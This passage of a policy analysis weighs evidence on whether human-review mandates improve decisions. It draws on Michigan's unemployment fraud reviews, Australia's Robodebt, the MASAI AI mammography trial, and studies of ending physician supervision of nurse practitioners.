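Investigators still got 44% of their findings wrong by the agency's own later standard. The agency's interim review, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), reports that it had re-examined 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other eight. Averaging turns this into $500 a week for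 all 13 weeks, so the person appears to have hidden eight weeks of work. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Staff had applied the same rule as the software, so their involvement did not correct the error.

Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency managed to reach the claimant and learned something new. From August 2015, trained staff made every fraud determination, but that didn't make the agency reliable. In the year to September 2016, administrative law judges reversed or modified its decisions in 41% of cases. (People who appeal aren't typical claimants, and the figure may well cover disputes that had nothing to do with fraud.)

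### Robodebt

Australia made the same averaging mistake on a far larger scale. Its welfare agency had long compared the income people declared each fortnight with the annual income employers reported to the tax office. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues (2017), who worked for the national ombudsman, describe the old procedure in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*. A compliance officer asked the person for payslips and, if that failed, generally wrote to the employer for payroll records. The officer could average the annual figure only after trying every other means. Staff could investigate about 20,000 cases a year this way.

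The automated system the media named Robodebt sent about 20,000 letters a week from September 2016. Recipients now had to disprove the discrepancy, and if they didn't answer, the system averaged the tax figure and created a debt. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online process. The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totaling A$1.751 billion, according to the official inquiry's overview, reproduced on the law blog barnoldlaw in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

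IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Robodebt inquiry calling the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. This strongly supports human-review mandates, but the government made other changes at the same time. It began treating unconfirmed tax data as enough to prove a debt, shifted the burden of proof to the recipient, and went back about five years, to jobs whose payslips many people no longer had. Its letters also left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would have to respond online.

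The manual version that the agency ran in 2015, before the online system existed, comes closer to a test. Staff did the work but relied on the same tax data when a recipient didn't respond, so a person applying that rule would have created much the same debts. The old procedure probably did protect people, because it required an officer to find out what someone had earned in each fortnight, but nobody has measured how much. The refunds can't be used to calculate an error rate, since they covered every debt based even partly on averaging, including those of people who owed something.

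Many people outside the process reviewed Robodebt. The government's lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging people's income might not be consistent with the law. The ombudsman investigated in 2017 and was satisfied that the system raised accurate debts on the information available. Members of the appeals tribunal cancelled a number of debts because an average couldn't prove what anyone had earned. The agency complied in those cases but kept averaging, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. Averaging continued until two Federal Court cases in 2019 forced the government to take further legal advice.

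In its recommendations on automation, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked for a clear way to have a decision reviewed, plain explanations of how the system works, business rules that independent experts can examine, and a body to audit automated decisions. It did not ask for a person to approve each decision, though a lawyer quoted by IDM summed up the inquiry's message as "There should have been a human in the loop".

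### Fewer readings, as many cancers found

Sweden's MASAI trial tested the effect of removing some human checks from breast-cancer screening. European screening programs normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to that standard or to screening in which AI sorted the images by risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images, two read the high-risk ones, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them. About 90% of the images were read once, and the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

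The main outcome was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose within two years of a clear screening or before the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, January 2026) reports the results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the raw counts.

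| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers designed the trial to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI, and it did. The press release reports a 12% reduction, but the data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The evidence for a rise in cancers found at screening is stronger. But screening found 76 more cancers while interval cancers fell by only 11, so some of the extra cancers may be ones that the next screening would have caught in time, or that would never have caused harm.

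The MASAI trial is good evidence against requiring two radiologists for every mammogram. It doesn't show that screening programs could do without radiologists, because at least one read every image. The ScreenTrustCAD trial is more direct evidence on that question. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports that in it, one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. Dividing one by the other suggests that the radiologist added about 6% to what the AI found, though the margins of error overlap. Before requiring a radiologist, a legislature would want to know that number and how many false alarms the radiologist prevented or caused.

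Results from routine practice agree with MASAI's. After Denmark's screening program introduced AI, the cancer detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings and false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, with little difference in the share of women called back. Neither comparison was randomized. Both compare radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, so they show that AI helps radiologists but don't measure how much radiologists improve the AI's decisions.

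### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers do best when they have something the machine lacks, and information is the most dependable advantage. Australia's compliance officers had payroll records, Michigan's staff sometimes reached the claimant, and the radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues improved when they saw the patient's history. A reviewer who sees only the software's summary, or applies its rule, will mostly agree with it.

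Gathering information takes far longer than the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each claim. The Australian agency expected to complete 783,000 assessments in 2016–17, about 39 times as many as its staff had completed by hand. To keep the old standard, it would have had to hire a huge number of staff or pursue far fewer people, and either would have eliminated the savings it had promised. A law that requires a reviewer but sets no limit on caseload allows an employer to lower its standard of review for the same reason.

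Reviewers need authority to overrule the machine, but that authority achieves little by itself. US judges have full authority to do so. Australia's tribunal members could cancel a debt but not the method that produced it, so they helped only the few people who appealed. Reviewers also need some idea of when to overrule the machine, and the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment asked for better guidance on this.

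The evidence on feedback is the thinnest. A screening program that records cancers diagnosed between screenings can show its radiologists what they missed, but an official who wrongly refuses a claim may get no feedback unless the claimant appeals or someone plants known errors in the caseload. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. That is sensible, but practice alone may not be enough. Researchers described an experiment in The Parliament Magazine in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of using it.

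Finally, for human review to work, errors can be neither too rare nor too common. When almost every decision is right, reviewers' attention fades. When most are wrong, as in Michigan, checking them one at a time is slow, and the agency should have switched the software off instead. Green makes the same argument about any algorithm that officials would trust only if people often overrode it. MASAI dealt with rare errors by using AI to choose which images a second radiologist would read, since only about six women in a thousand had a cancer to find. It didn't test what would happen if no one read the low-risk nine-tenths of the images.

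## What happened to patients when nurse practitioners no longer needed a physician's supervision?

A nurse practitioner is a registered nurse with a graduate degree who can diagnose illnesses, order tests and prescribe drugs. Many US states once allowed this only under a physician's supervision but have since granted full practice authority, which lets nurse practitioners treat and prescribe on their own. The reform resembles repealing a human-review mandate, because the law stops requiring a more highly trained person to oversee someone else's decisions. States made the change at different times, so researchers can compare patients with and without the requirement.

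Ahn (2025), in *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes*, lists 21 states that dropped the supervision requirement between 2006 and 2021. Wisconsin dropped it in August 2025, according to Hatfield's *Should Nurse Practitioners Have Full Practice Authority?* (2025). Becker's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* gives a total of 27 states and Washington, D.C., but totals differ between sources, probably because some states still require a period of supervised practice first. Under the old rules, a physician might have to review patients' charts, be on site, or sign a written protocol listing the conditions a nurse practitioner could treat.

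The comparison with AI review has limits. Nurse practitioners have 500 to 720 hours of clinical training, compared with 10,000 to 16,000 for physicians, according to the American Medical Association, quoted in *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED* (Brooks, 2023). But they also hold a state license and can be sued for malpractice, and both safeguards remained when a state ended supervision. *Healthcare Licensing and Liability* (McMichael, 2020) argues that liability deters unsafe care better without the restrictions. An AI system may have neither safeguard, so removing its reviewer could leave patients unprotected. Copies of the same software also make the same mistake in every clinic that uses it, unlike nurse practitioners, who differ from one another.

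Good results from ending physician supervision of nurse practitioners are therefore weak evidence that AI needs no reviewer, though they are more useful for judging whether a decision-maker who is already competent does better with a required reviewer who has more credentials.

### When states changed the law

Most research on the reform uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that altered a law with the change in places that did not. *High-Risk Opioid Prescribing and Nurse Practitioner Independence* (Cusimano and Maestas, 2024) uses this method to compare six states that ended supervision between 2014 and 2019 with ten neighboring states that kept it. In 2020 the AMA had opposed more independence for California's nurse practitioners, partly because it expected them to overprescribe opioids. Opioid prescriptions fell by about 15% in the reforming states, but they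 also fell by about 16% in the neighboring states, and the full month-by-month analysis estimated the reform's effect at zero. The riskiest prescribing did not change either, though the margin of error allows for a rise of up to about 7% in opioid prescriptions that overlapped with a sedative.

The method assumes that the two groups of states would have followed parallel trends without the reform. Their trends did match beforehand, but researchers can't test whether they would have kept matching afterward. For example, a state might expand public health insurance in the same year that it ends supervision. The standard version of the method can also give misleading results when states adopt a law at different times and its effects vary. Recent studies use corrected versions, which is a reason for a little more caution about older results.

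The largest claimed benefit is fewer deaths. McMichael (2023), in *Supply-Side Health Policy*, studied deaths sensitive to health care access, using US data from 2005 to 2019. The study found that relaxing the rules for nurse practitioners reduced these deaths by 12 per 100,000 people, and relaxing similar rules for physician assistants reduced them by 10. The reductions were larger in rural areas, as expected if the reform brought care to people who would otherwise have gone without it. But if 12 per 100,000 is a yearly rate, it equals more than 1% of all US deaths. That is a large effect for a change in supervision rules, and some of it may come from other differences between the states.

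For some conditions, timely care outside the hospital, such as a new prescription for diabetes, can often prevent a hospital admission. In *The Impact of Scope of Practice Laws on Healthcare*, a talk to nursing regulators, McMichael (2026) described a study of seven such conditions in more than 20 states between 2010 and 2019. Full practice authority clearly reduced admissions for diabetes and high blood pressure. It had less effect on admissions for asthma and chronic lung disease, and the estimate for heart failure was too imprecise to interpret. The reductions were largest among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

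Patients whom hospitals still admitted for diabetes or high blood pressure stayed longer on average, but this may have happened because better access to care kept less sick patients out of the hospital. If 100 people would have been admitted and better access keeps the 20 least sick at home, the other 80 are sicker on average than the original 100, so the average stay gets longer although nobody's health has worsened. This explanation fits McMichael's view that the reform works by improving access. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing, which recommends full practice authority, funded the study. A related paper, summarized by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found the most consistent reductions among privately insured patients. That is harder to reconcile with the idea that the reform mainly helps people who struggle to get care.

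Other studies mostly point the same way. In Ahn's summary of earlier work, Traczynski and Udalova (2018) found more office visits and routine checkups and fewer emergency visits after the reform, and Alexander and Schnell (2019) found better mental health. *Variations in Nurse Practitioner full practice authority in the United States*, a national study, also found more visits led by nurse practitioners and fewer non-urgent trips to emergency departments. McMichael, in a paper for the Mercatus Center, estimated that ending the restrictions cut opioid-related deaths by 5% to 11%. Researchers have begun to look at children as well. *Nurse Practitioner Scope-of-Practice Laws and Preventable Pediatric Hospitalizations* (2026) takes the question about preventable admissions to younger patients, and *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health* found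 that parents rated their children's health higher after the reform. (A parent's rating is a softer measure than a death or an admission.)

Childbirth is a better test of supervision itself because women give birth whatever the law says, so lifting restrictions brings in fewer new patients. In *Competitive Effects of Scope of Practice Restrictions*, Markowitz, Adams and colleagues (2017) studied certified nurse midwives, who are trained in both nursing and midwifery. They found that restrictions on these midwives, including physician oversight, neither improved nor worsened measures of infant health. States without the restrictions had fewer induced labors and Cesarean sections.

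Ahn found less favorable results in a national health survey from 2010 to 2019. After the reform, people with three or more chronic conditions saw nurse practitioners more often and primary care physicians less often. Diagnoses of high blood pressure, diabetes and arthritis increased. People also rated their own health lower, though not by a clinically substantial amount, and the sickest patients went to the emergency department more often. Hospitalizations did not change.

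Ahn lists several possible explanations for why people rated their health lower, with very different implications for the reform. Nurse practitioners may have found illnesses that physicians had missed, and the ratings may have fallen partly because patients learned they had a disease. Nurse practitioners may also have overdiagnosed patients or treated them less well. Some evidence points toward the last two explanations. Nurse practitioners prescribed more drugs after the reform, and Ahn found little sign that they followed antibiotic guidelines more closely. Hospitalizations didn't rise, so any harm was probably not severe, but Ahn's study suggests that more visits don't necessarily mean better health.

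### Nurse practitioners and physicians in the same emergency departments

Studies of state laws follow whole populations, so they can't show whether a given patient does better with a physician or with a nurse practitioner. Small randomized trials, mostly in primary care, have generally found no difference between the two. Some compared fewer than ten physicians with fewer than ten nurse practitioners, too few to detect a modest difference.

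*The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen 2022, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2026) used far more data. The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans, gave its nurse practitioners full practice authority in December 2016. The paper covers 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 VHA emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020. The departments employed 1,348 physicians and 156 nurse practitioners over that time.

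The departments sent nurse practitioners younger patients with fewer other illnesses, which biases a simple comparison in their favor. Nurse practitioners' patients left after 120 minutes on average, compared with 175 for physicians' patients, and their care cost $813 instead of $978. Within 30 days, 0.8% of them had a preventable hospitalization, compared with 1.4% of physicians' patients. Adjusting for everything in the medical records shrinks the cost gap by two-thirds, and differences not in the records could explain the rest.

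Chan and Chen got around this with an instrumental variable, something that affects who treats a patient but is otherwise unrelated to how the patient fares. They used the number of nurse practitioners on duty. Departments set their schedules months ahead, and patients don't know who is working. A patient who arrives on a Tuesday when two nurse practitioners are on duty is more likely to see one than a similar patient who arrives on a Tuesday when none are.

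When one more nurse practitioner is on duty, about 1,860 more of every 10,000 arriving patients see a nurse practitioner. The results imply four or five extra preventable hospitalizations among the 10,000. If the schedule affects patients only through who treats them, those 1,860 patients account for the whole increase, so seeing a nurse practitioner raised their risk of a preventable hospitalization by about 0.25 percentage points. Chan and Chen tested that assumption in several ways. Patients' recorded health was about the same regardless of how many nurse practitioners were working, and physicians' own patients did no worse when nurse practitioners were there.

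The table shows the effect of seeing a nurse practitioner instead of a physician.

| Patients | Length of stay | Cost of visit | Preventable hospitalizations within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | +11% (18 minutes) | +7% ($66) | +0.25 points (20% above the average rate) |
| The quarter with the most other illnesses | +28% | +12% | No significant difference |
| The most severe 5% of cases | +99% | +25% | −3 points |

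Chan and Chen found no significant effect on deaths within 30 days. The average death rate was only 1.2%, and the data are consistent with anything from a decrease of 0.34 percentage points to an increase of 0.11, so the study can't show whether mortality differs.

In the study, the gap between nurse practitioners and physicians was smaller in simple cases for time and money, but not for preventable hospitalizations, which nurse practitioners raised significantly among the less complex patients. With the most severe cases, they admitted far more people to the hospital at the first visit (26 percentage points more), which may be why fewer came back later. A department that gave nurse practitioners only its easy cases would therefore save money compared with giving them an average mix, but it would not necessarily close the gap in quality.

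Some of the extra cost came from caution. Nurse practitioners asked for 11% more consultations and ordered 8% more CT scans and 7% more X-rays. They prescribed opioids 20% less often, and their patients later developed opioid use disorder about as often as physicians' patients did. They prescribed antibiotics 6% more often, yet more of their patients returned with infections. Experience narrowed the gap in length of stay but not in preventable hospitalizations.

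Chan and Chen estimate that the VHA would spend $129 million more a year if nurse practitioners treated a quarter of its emergency patients, after subtracting the savings from their lower wages and assuming that one nurse practitioner can replace one physician. If they treated only the least complex quarter, the extra cost would be about $29 million a year. These estimates are uncertain. Before subtracting the wage savings, the range for an average quarter of patients runs from a saving of $16 million to a cost of $411 million.

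Performance varied more among individuals than between the professions. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner outperformed a randomly chosen physician up to 38% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the professions were equally good. Performance was measured by the cost of patients' care, including later preventable hospitalizations. Within either profession, a provider at the 25th percentile of performance added about $900,000 more a year in spending than one at the 75th, roughly three times the average gap between the professions. A physician's license is therefore an informative but crude guide to how well someone will treat emergency patients, and a law that requires the license will exclude many people who would do better than some who hold it.

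### What the emergency study leaves open

Nursing organizations objected as soon as the working paper appeared. Brooks quotes Wesley Davis, president of the American Academy of Emergency Nurse Practitioners, who criticized its small sample from one work setting, its lack of peer review, and conclusions that the unadjusted data didn't support. April Kapu, president of the American Association of Nurse Practitioners, and the Emergency Nurses Association raised similar concerns.

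Some of these objections are no longer convincing. The paper has since appeared in a leading peer-reviewed journal, and a larger version of the analysis, with 491 nurse practitioners and 110 emergency departments, gave similar results. The unadjusted data favor nurse practitioners only because they saw healthier patients, a difference the instrumental variable was meant to correct for. The objection that the results may not generalize is stronger, because about 91% of the patients were men, all were in the veterans' system, and only about 4% of US nurse practitioners work in emergency care.

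The AMA responded to the study by stressing the importance of physician-led teams, but Chan and Chen compared nurse practitioners with physicians, not supervised nurse practitioners with unsupervised ones. A supervising physician might have prevented the extra hospitalizations, or might have signed the charts and changed nothing. Nurse practitioners' patients did no better on days when stronger physicians were on duty, although that is weak evidence about formal supervision. In *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, an interview the AMA published in 2026, Chan told Smith that researchers should look at whether supervision or collaboration narrows the gap between nurse practitioners and physicians.

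Evidence from primary care, where about a third of nurse practitioners work, looks better for them. *Doing More with Less* (Currie and Zhang, 2025) used the near-random assignment of veterans to primary care providers. According to Chan and Chen, the result is that nurse practitioners and physician assistants, taken together, may do no worse than physicians. But the VHA still largely required supervision before December 2016, the period most of the data come from, so the result could mean that nurse practitioners are as good as physicians at this work or that supervision made up the difference. The individual provider still matters, since Currie and Zhang found that patients of a provider one standard deviation better at mental health care had a 3.8% lower risk of death over three years.

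The Cato Institute cites another VHA study, from 2020, of 806,434 patients whose physician had left. Patients reassigned to a nurse practitioner had similar costs and outcomes to those reassigned to another physician, and fewer hospital stays. Cato regards the study as close to a randomized experiment. But Chan and Chen list a 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues, apparently the same study, among those in which differences between the two groups of patients limit the conclusions.

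### How a law can help while the average visit gets worse

The state-law studies and Chan and Chen's study can both be right because they measure different things. The state-law studies measure what happens to everyone after the law changes, including people who had no care before. Chan and Chen measured what happens to a patient who sees a nurse practitioner instead of a physician. Chan made the same distinction in the interview with Smith.

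Suppose a region has 10,000 people with diabetes. Each year, 5% of those who see a physician are hospitalized, compared with 6% of those who see a nurse practitioner and 10% of those who see neither. Then the state stops requiring physicians to supervise nurse practitioners, and more nurse practitioners open clinics.

| Care | Share hospitalized | People before the reform | People after the reform |
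|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 5% | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| Nurse practitioner | 6% | 0 | 2,500 |
| None | 10% | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| **Total hospitalized** | | **650** | **600** |

Suppose 1,000 people leave their physician for a nurse practitioner and have 10 more hospitalizations, and 1,500 people who had no care start seeing a nurse practitioner and have 60 fewer. A difference-in-differences study would find 50 fewer hospitalizations overall, while a study like Chan and Chen's would find a 20% higher hospitalization rate among patients of nurse practitioners than among patients of physicians. If the effects per person stayed the same, the reform would reduce hospitalizations overall unless more than four people switched for every person who gained care.

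The same law could therefore help patients in a rural county with few doctors and harm them in a city with plenty. In an emergency department, nearly every patient sees someone eventually, so the gain from adding nurse practitioners is mostly a shorter wait. Chan and Chen accept that this gain can justify hiring them when physicians are scarce.

The evidence is mixed on how many patients are new and how many switched from physicians. Traczynski and Udalova found extra office visits, which suggests new patients, while the sickest patients in Ahn's study appear to have switched. Chan and Chen report that Stange (2014) found that a larger supply of nurse practitioners had little effect on access or on how much care people used. But each patient who switches frees some of a physician's time, and McMichael suggests that some of the people who gain care after the reform get it from physicians.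 The example assumes that the physicians replace none of the 1,000 patients they lose, which is probably too pessimistic.

Neither kind of study isolates the value of the supervisor's checks. A state-law study measures the combined health effect of the errors that supervisors correct, the good decisions they wrongly change and the people who go without care. If health improves after a state drops the requirement, supervision did more harm than good, but supervisors may still have caught some serious errors.

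The studies of what nurse practitioners do come closer to measuring the checks. Opioid prescribing did not change, and McMichael (2025), in *Scope-of-Practice Laws and the Practice Patterns of Nurse Practitioners and Physician Assistants*, found that neither nurse practitioners nor physician assistants changed how they cared for patients after the rules were removed. There was also little sign that either group had moved into specialty services. Cusimano and Maestas offer several explanations for their result. Nurse practitioners may have kept consulting physicians without a legal duty to do so, in which case the review was useful but the law was unnecessary. Physicians may never have supervised carefully, in which case the law required a review that hardly took place. Or physicians may have cut their own risky prescribing enough to hide an increase among nurse practitioners.

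### When licensing saved mothers' lives

Restrictions on who may treat patients can work, and the best example is the laws that first required American midwives to hold a license. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) studied these laws in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*. Around 1900, midwives attended roughly half of US births, usually at home and without supervision. About 700 mothers died for every 100,000 live births. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen cities and towns began requiring licenses.

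Maternal deaths fell by 7% to 8% in states that began licensing midwives, relative to states that didn't. If midwives attended 40% of births, as one estimate for the years before the First World War suggests, deaths among their patients fell by about 18%. Deaths did not start to fall in the year before a law took effect, which would have suggested another cause. If general improvements in hygiene explained the result, deaths from sepsis and tetanus unrelated to childbirth should also have fallen along with the new laws, but they didn't.

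Some of the laws required very little. Mississippi had no exam and judged applicants on their character, cleanliness, intelligence and reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases, while California required an exam and a diploma from a recognized midwifery school. Cleanliness alone could have mattered a great deal, because nearly half of the deaths came from childbed fever, an infection that attendants could carry from one woman to the next.

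The doctors who campaigned for these laws clearly stood to benefit from them. Many blamed midwives for the fevers, and some wanted to abolish midwifery. Yet studies at the time found higher death rates among women attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. Many of the midwives were Black or immigrant women with little political influence. The laws still saved lives, even though a critic in 1915 could reasonably have called the campaign for them protectionist.

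Anderson and colleagues caution that introducing regulation may have a very different effect from adjusting the rules where everyone already holds a license. Modern evidence on nurse midwives suggests the same, since requiring a physician to supervise trained, licensed midwives made no measurable difference to babies' health.

An AI system that starts treating patients without being independently tested is in some ways more like an unlicensed midwife in 1900 than a nurse practitioner today. Requiring its developer to prove a minimum level of competence would resemble the midwife laws, while requiring a physician to approve its decisions would resemble the supervision rules. There is much weaker evidence that the supervision rules protected patients than that the midwife laws did.

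## Who was paid for physician supervision, and how much supervising took place?

Cusimano and Maestas thought physicians might never have supervised nurse practitioners carefully. If so, ending the requirement removed very little actual supervision. To find out, we need to know what the laws required, what physicians did, and who paid them for it.

### What the laws required

Most of the laws required a collaborative practice agreement, a contract that sets out what the nurse practitioner may do and how a physician will oversee it. Styrsky, Matias and Cavanaugh (2025), in *Restrictions to Care*, counted 16 states that required one permanently and 17 that required one only for an initial period. (They wrote for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which challenges these laws in court.)

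The physician's duties under the contract varied widely by state. According to a chart from NNPEN (2017), a nurse practitioners' network, an Alabama physician had to visit each practice site four times a year, be present for 10% of the nurse practitioner's hours, and supervise no more than the equivalent of three full-time nurse practitioners. California capped the number at four but required no visits. Arkansas required an agreement but no meetings or time on site, and it set no cap. In Tennessee, a physician may have to review a set percentage of charts every 30 days, according to *Chart Review Requirements by State (NP Guide)* (Turitzin, 2026). One state in a list by the emergency physicians' association, ACEP (2024), requires the physician to be within 75 miles.

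These numbers don't look like estimates of how much supervision is safe. Among states that let nurse practitioners work independently after a trial period, the period runs from 750 hours in Colorado to 6,240 in Arkansas (Phillips, 2026, *38th Annual APRN Legislative Update*). Florida has set supervision ratios for emergency physicians, although *Emergency Physician Assessment of Productivity and Supervision Practices* (Schreyer, Kuhn and Norton, 2025) describes a lack of data on safe standards. An arbitrary number can still do some good, as speed limits do, but only if people follow it.

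### What physicians charged

The best fee data come from *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements* (Martin and Alexander, 2019), which reports a 2017 survey of 8,701 advanced practice nurses in 29 states, 80% of them nurse practitioners. Martin and Alexander both worked for the National Council of State Boards of Nursing, which favors full practice authority. Of the nurses who had an agreement, 20% said that they or their employer paid a fee for it. Only about 4% paid a monthly fee themselves. Their median fee was $500 a month, or $6,000 a year, and the fees ranged from $4 to $4,167 a month.

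Nurses who worked apart from physicians were more likely to report a fee. In practices that nurses ran, 54% reported one, compared with 10% in physicians' practices. The share was 13% when the physician worked in the same office and 35% when the physician worked in another town. So physicians charged more often when they were less able to observe the nurse's work. There may be an innocent reason for this, since a physician who employs a nurse practitioner already profits from the nurse's work and has no need to charge.

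Part of that profit comes from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. It pays 85% of the physician's rate when a nurse practitioner bills for an office visit, but 100% when the practice bills for the same visit under a supervising physician's name. The physician must be on the premises but need not see the patient. Patel, Huskamp and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Of Indirect Billing To Medicare For Nurse Practitioner And Physician Assistant Office Visits*, estimated that practices billed 30.6 million visits this way in 2018, costing Medicare about $194 million extra. This billing was more common in states that restricted nurse practitioners. Medicare originally allowed it in order to cover the cost of supervision, but pays the same amount however little supervision takes place.

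Nurse practitioners who work for themselves have to find a supervising physician, and some companies now charge to introduce them to one. Vitaglione (2025), reporting from North Carolina for NC Health News, describes companies that advertise supervision to physicians as a "side hustle". One nurse practitioner paid $1,150 a month for a 15-minute conversation about a single patient, or $4,600 an hour, split between the company and the physician. Another, who paid $750 a month, said the supervisor sent one group text a month to about ten nurse practitioners. If the others paid the same, the group paid about $7,500 for each text. A third paid $6,000 a year for supervision, and the texts with the supervisor consisted of greetings and assurances that all was well.

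These accounts come from people who want the law repealed, and the companies describe their services differently. An executive at Doctors For Providers told Vitaglione that its clients get a backup if a physician quits, and help with the legal requirements of different states. There also seems to be a shortage of willing physicians. Many large health systems forbid their physicians to supervise anyone outside the system, so independent nurse practitioners compete for the few who remain.

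### How often anyone looked

In Martin and Alexander's survey, 57% of nurses with an agreement said the physician reviewed their medical records, and about half met the physician in person at least once a month. A more recent survey of 1,486 North Carolina nurse practitioners found less contact. According to JUCM's *NPs Have Little Interaction With Supervising Physicians*, 45% said their supervisor had never reviewed their notes or care plans, and 35% had not shared a practice site with their supervisor in the previous six months. Some of those supervisors may have been complying with the law. North Carolina does not require supervisors to review a set number of charts, according to Turitzin's *How many charts must a collaborating physician review for a North Carolina NP?* (2026), but it requires scheduled meetings and ongoing quality review.

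A new graduate could reasonably need more supervision than a nurse practitioner with 20 years of experience. *An Assessment of Physician Supervision of Nurse Practitioners* (Rudner and Kung, 2017) found that in Florida, more experienced nurse practitioners on average had fewer records reviewed and worked more often without a physician on site. But some beginners had no oversight, and some nurse practitioners with more than 20 years of experience had a lot.

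The AMA's *Survey Insights* (2025) reported more favorable results, with 88% of nurse practitioners on physician-led teams satisfied with the arrangement and 98% seeing a benefit in discussing complex cases with physicians. The AMA counted anyone with a collaborating physician or a written agreement as part of such a team, and it did not report how often physicians reviewed charts. Its results are compatible with the other findings. In Martin and Alexander's survey, 94% had discussed at least one case with a physician on their team in the past month. Evidently, nurse practitioners often consult physicians, but many get little from the one whose signature the law requires. All these figures come from nurses' own accounts, so an audit of charts would be better evidence.

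### Pay and prices

Supervision rules can affect incomes through more than fees. In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) found that when nurse practitioners gained independence, their wages rose and physicians' wages fell. They also found that strict rules raised the price of a well-child visit, a routine checkup, by 3% to 16%, with no evidence of a change in quality.

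In their 2014 working paper, Kleiner, Marier and colleagues sorted states by whether nurse practitioners could prescribe controlled substances, such as cough syrup with codeine, on their own, only under a physician's supervision, or not at all. In their difference-in-differences analysis, supervised prescribing lowered nurse practitioners' hourly pay by about 14% and raised physicians' by about 7%, compared with independent prescribing. Under supervision, nurse practitioners also worked fewer hours and physicians worked more.

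The wage results deserve less confidence than the paper gives them. Few states changed their laws, and during the years the pay data cover (2002 to 2009), only Idaho clearly moved from supervised to independent prescribing, though Colorado and Maryland did so at the very end. The census data don't identify nurse practitioners, so the researchers used registered nurses with graduate degrees, a group that includes managers and teachers. The physician sample included surgeons, who hardly compete with nurse practitioners.

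A 7% gain is also large. It comes to roughly $10,000 a year per physician in 2002 dollars, far more than supervision fees could supply, since physicians outnumbered nurse practitioners several times over. Any such gain would have to come mostly from physicians keeping work that nurse practitioners would otherwise have done. Yet a complete ban on nurse practitioners prescribing controlled substances, which ought to protect physicians' work best, showed no effect on their pay. (A physician can sell supervision but can't sell a ban, which might explain the difference, but so might chance.)

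*The impact of full practice authority on nurse practitioner compensation* (Tracy, Russell and colleagues, 2023) supports half of the wage result. In its survey of 5,770 nurse practitioners, those in states with full practice authority earned more and were more likely to own a practice, though the paper describes the gains as modest.

The price evidence is somewhat better, because it comes from almost 30 million insurance claims for well-child visits, a standard service. The first estimates were that supervised prescribing added about $6 to a visit that typically cost about $100, and that a ban on prescribing added about $16. To check whether something else had pushed up prices in those states, Kleiner and colleagues compared the visits with dental procedures, which nurse practitioners' rules shouldn't affect, and compared prices on either side of state lines within the same metropolitan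 area. In both checks, either type of rule added about $4 to $6, so the $16 estimate is probably too high. The state-line result also depends on controls for differences between states, and disappears without them. An increase of around 5% is plausible but not certain.

### What "no change in quality" can show

Kleiner and colleagues measured quality by infant mortality and physicians' malpractice premiums. Neither changed detectably. This result rules out large effects, but the size of effect it can rule out depends on the measure.

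Suppose 7 of every 1,000 infants in a state die, nurse practitioners look after a tenth of all infants, and ending supervision raises the risk of death for those infants by 5%. The state's infant death rate would rise from 7 to 7.035 per 1,000. That would be a serious harm to the families involved, but a study of a few states could not distinguish it from ordinary variation. The premium data are imprecise too. For internal medicine physicians, they are consistent with premiums being anywhere from about a sixth lower to a sixth higher under independent prescribing than under a ban.

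Another problem is that physicians' premiums could fall when nurse practitioners gain independence even if patients' care got worse, because independence moves responsibility away from the physician. Patients can sue a supervising physician over a nurse practitioner's mistake. McMichael (2017), in *The Extraregulatory Effect of Nurse Practitioner Scope-of-Practice Laws on Physician Malpractice Rates*, found that less restrictive laws cut the number of malpractice payments made for physicians by as much as 31%.

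Researchers can measure the price of a checkup far more precisely than its quality. A rule that raised both slightly would therefore tend to look as if it raised prices without helping patients. The studies of hospital admissions and births in the previous section are better evidence on quality than anything in this paper.

### What repeal changed

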